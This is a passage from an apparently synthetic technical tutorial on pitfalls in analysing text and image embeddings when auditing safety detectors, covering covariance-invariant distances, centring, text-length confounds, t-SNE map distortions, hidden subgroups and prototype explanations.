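Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem because it adjusts to the covariance of the embeddings. If $Q$ transforms the embeddings, their covariance becomes $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, and

$$(Qz-Q\mu)^\top(Q\Sigma Q^\top)^{-1}(Qz-Q\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

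An auditor can check a claim based on cosines by repeating the analysis with this distance, and again on encoders trained from different random seeds. If two types of attack are close together in only one of five encoders, their closeness is weak evidence that the attacks are similar.

### A component that all texts share

Even with a fixed scale, unrelated texts need not have a cosine of zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that for many encoders the average was far from zero. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between random pairs is almost exactly the squared length of this average vector.

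The table gives the average cosine between unrelated texts for six encoders. The values for MiniLM and E5 follow from the lengths that Ren and colleagues report. Those for mpnet, BGE and DeBERTa come from Reddit comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026). The value for GPT-2 comes from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026).

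| Encoder | Trained to compare sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Yes | 0.04 |
| mpnet | Yes | 0.11 |
| BGE | Yes | 0.52 |
| E5-large-instruct | Yes | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | No | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 |

A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two prompts would be unusually high with mpnet but below average with GPT-2. An auditor who reports a cosine similarity should also report the average for random pairs from the same encoder.

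Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the component they share. Two texts at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), centring moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine becomes −1. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a large effect in real data. Centring lowered the cosine between average embeddings at successive times from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39, so most of the apparent stability came from the shared component.

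Centring can also make clusters look more distinct than they are, because it brings the average cosine between vectors of similar length close to zero, as in the calculation for neural collapse. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centroids in a small language model from 0.362 to 0.002. This drop shows how large the centroids' shared component was, but it doesn't show that the clusters have nothing in common.

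Centring alone does not affect a detector that ranks inputs by Euclidean distance, because subtracting the same vector from two points leaves the distance between them unchanged. Renormalising the embeddings afterwards can change the ranking. When Ren and colleagues removed the direction of the average embedding from the outputs of five encoders and renormalised, average scores on several hundred benchmark tasks changed by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Whitening, which also gives all directions equal variance, lowered every encoder's score, by up to 5.18 points, so some of the uneven variance is evidently useful.

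The benefit is larger when a few directions dominate the space. In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41% of the variance. Parupudi compared 19 encoders on sentence pairs labelled for similarity of meaning. In the nine encoders with the most dominant directions, removing the top ten directions raised the average correlation between cosines and labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014. Most of the encoders trained to compare sentences were in this second group, so cosine is usually reasonable for them. It is riskier for vectors taken directly from a language model.

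### Text length and compactness

Differences in text length can make one group of texts look more compact than another. Liu reported that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, while those of liberal users changed far less, as measured by the average cosine between DeBERTa embeddings. Liu and Shu later took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, even though the comments and authors were the same. That rise is about eight times the change of 0.0081 reported in the earlier study.

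Liu and Shu then replaced every comment in the original comparison with a random one of about the same length. This removed any effect of topic, author or date, but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Conservative users' comments had become shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking. In the earlier analysis, this appeared as a change in how similar the comments were. Once they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of three encoders.

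A safety audit could make the same mistake. Jailbreak prompts are often much longer than direct requests, so they might form a tighter cluster for that reason alone. To check, an auditor can replace each prompt with a random one of the same length from the pooled data. Whatever difference in compactness remains must come from length.

Centring cannot safely replace this check. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers received an idea from an AI system. The original study had found that these writers' stories were more alike than those of writers without help, and Liu and Shu found the same using uncentred embeddings from three encoders. After they centred and renormalised the embeddings, all three encoders gave the opposite result.

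The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so centring left them with shorter vectors, and renormalising magnified the small differences between them. Suppose centring leaves two typical texts at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), and two unusual ones at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The typical texts are 0.02 apart and the unusual ones are 1 apart, yet the typical pair has a cosine similarity of −1 and the unusual pair has one of 0.6. The average squared distance to a group's own centroid doesn't have this problem, because centring leaves it unchanged.

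### What a map can hide

Researchers often support claims about clusters with a two-dimensional map made by t-SNE or UMAP. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts its distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The algorithm then arranges points on the map so that a slightly different formula, applied to the map distances, gives similar probabilities.

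Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this formula in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to show that readers can't tell from a map how well separated the clusters are in the original data. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay the same.

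Two datasets can produce the same map with two clear clusters even when the clusters are much less separated in one of them. Suppose squared distances in the first dataset are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so the distances are 1 and 3 and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives a second dataset with distances of 10.05 and 10.44 and a silhouette score of 0.04. Bergam and colleagues built such a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters were much less separated.

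Maps are also a poor way to find OOD inputs. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point substantially farther away than all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often appeared inside clusters. Adding a single point at the average of a high-dimensional dataset could make two real clusters merge on the map.

Biologists who study gene activity in individual cells use these maps heavily but disagree about their value. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the maps are counterproductive for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but find that they can still show which cells are neighbours or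 belong to the same class. Bergam and colleagues' construction is compatible with both positions, because adding a constant changes the relative sizes of distances but not their order.

In *scBubbletree*'s example of more than 1.3 million mouse brain cells, pairs of cells at similar distances on a t-SNE or UMAP map were at widely varying distances in a 20-dimensional version of the data. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters on such maps. It recommends t-SNE and UMAP for spotting possible clusters, but not for judging how far apart they are. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the sizes of clusters on a map may not match their sizes in the original space.

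An auditor should therefore treat a map as a source of hypotheses and test each one in the original embedding space.

| What the map seems to show | Measurement in the original space |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts are separate | Neighbour purity, or a classifier's accuracy on new prompts |
| One cluster is tighter than another | Average squared distance to each cluster's centroid |
| Fraud is closer to malware than to violence | Distances between the three centroids |
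| A prompt is unlike the others | Distance to its nearest neighbours, compared with typical prompts |

The auditor should also draw the map several times with different random seeds, because each run can give a different picture (*All the single cells*, 2024). A feature that appears in only one run is probably an accident of the layout, but even one that appears every time can be a distortion, because the effect of adding a constant doesn't depend on the seed.

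### Subgroups under one label

An average over a class can hide a subgroup for which a detector works badly. Suppose a test set has 950 requests for help with violence and 50 for help with fraud, all labelled "harmful". If the detector catches 98% of the first group and 20% of the second, it catches 94.1% overall. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) addresses this problem, where a coarse label covers finer groups.

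When nobody has labelled the subgroups, clustering the embeddings of one class at a time may reveal them. Yang and colleagues merged image classes into pairs and recovered the original classes this way. SPROD starts with images that lie closer to the wrong class to find misleading backgrounds. For a prompt filter, an auditor could cluster the harmful prompts, assign new harmful prompts to the nearest cluster and compute the detection rate for each cluster. In the example, a cluster of mostly fraud requests would stand out with a detection rate near 20%.

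Clustering can miss subgroups within a class. If the encoder places fraud and violence in the same region, as it may after collapse, no clustering of its embeddings can separate them. Clustering can also produce false subgroups, because k-means returns as many clusters as the auditor requests. Running k-means on random halves of the data shows whether the same groups reappear.

### What people see in a cluster

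After an algorithm finds a group, someone has to decide what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this step for slice discovery, which searches for groups of inputs on which a model makes many errors. People who looked at the same group of images proposed different explanations for the errors. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it.

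Suppose a group contains 20 misclassified photographs of dogs, and 16 of them show snow. Snow could explain the errors, but the dogs in these photographs may also be unusually small, and the model may classify larger dogs in snow correctly. We can't tell which explanation is right from this group because it contains only errors.

An auditor can test a description of a cluster by collecting new inputs that match it, including ones outside the cluster, and measuring the error rate. If a cluster seems to contain fraud requests, the auditor can collect other fraud requests and check whether they land in the cluster and whether the detector misses them. Several people should describe the cluster before seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, the auditor has several hypotheses to test.

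### Explanations by prototype

Some image classifiers explain a decision by showing a similar example. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced one called ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with learned prototypes. Each prototype stands for part of an image, such as a bird's head, instead of a whole class. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing which patches look like which prototypes, and these comparisons are part of how it computes the decision.

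The explanation assumes that patches with similar embeddings also look alike to people. *This Looks Like That* reports that a prototype's nearest patches in the data generally show the same concept. For one prototype, they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that this assumption can fail. They misled ProtoPNet with specially crafted noise in one experiment and with artefacts of JPEG image compression in another. In both, the similarities it computed could lead to incoherent decisions. The two papers' findings are compatible, because the patches nearest to a prototype in an ordinary photo collection may all look alike even if the network also places very different patches close to that prototype.

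Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in an embedding. Suppose one coordinate is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 shifts the coordinate by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice these changes, but together they could move a patch next to a prototype that it doesn't resemble.

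The same caution applies to a prompt filter that justifies an alarm by showing the most similar known attack. The filter should also show the distance to that attack and how that distance compares with typical distances between unrelated prompts. An auditor can change details that should not matter, such as a photograph's compression or a prompt's formatting, and see whether the nearest example changes. The auditor can also test whether people see the similarity by showing them an input, its nearest example and several random examples from the same class, and asking which example is most similar to the input. If they choose the nearest example no more often than chance, it doesn't explain the decision to them.
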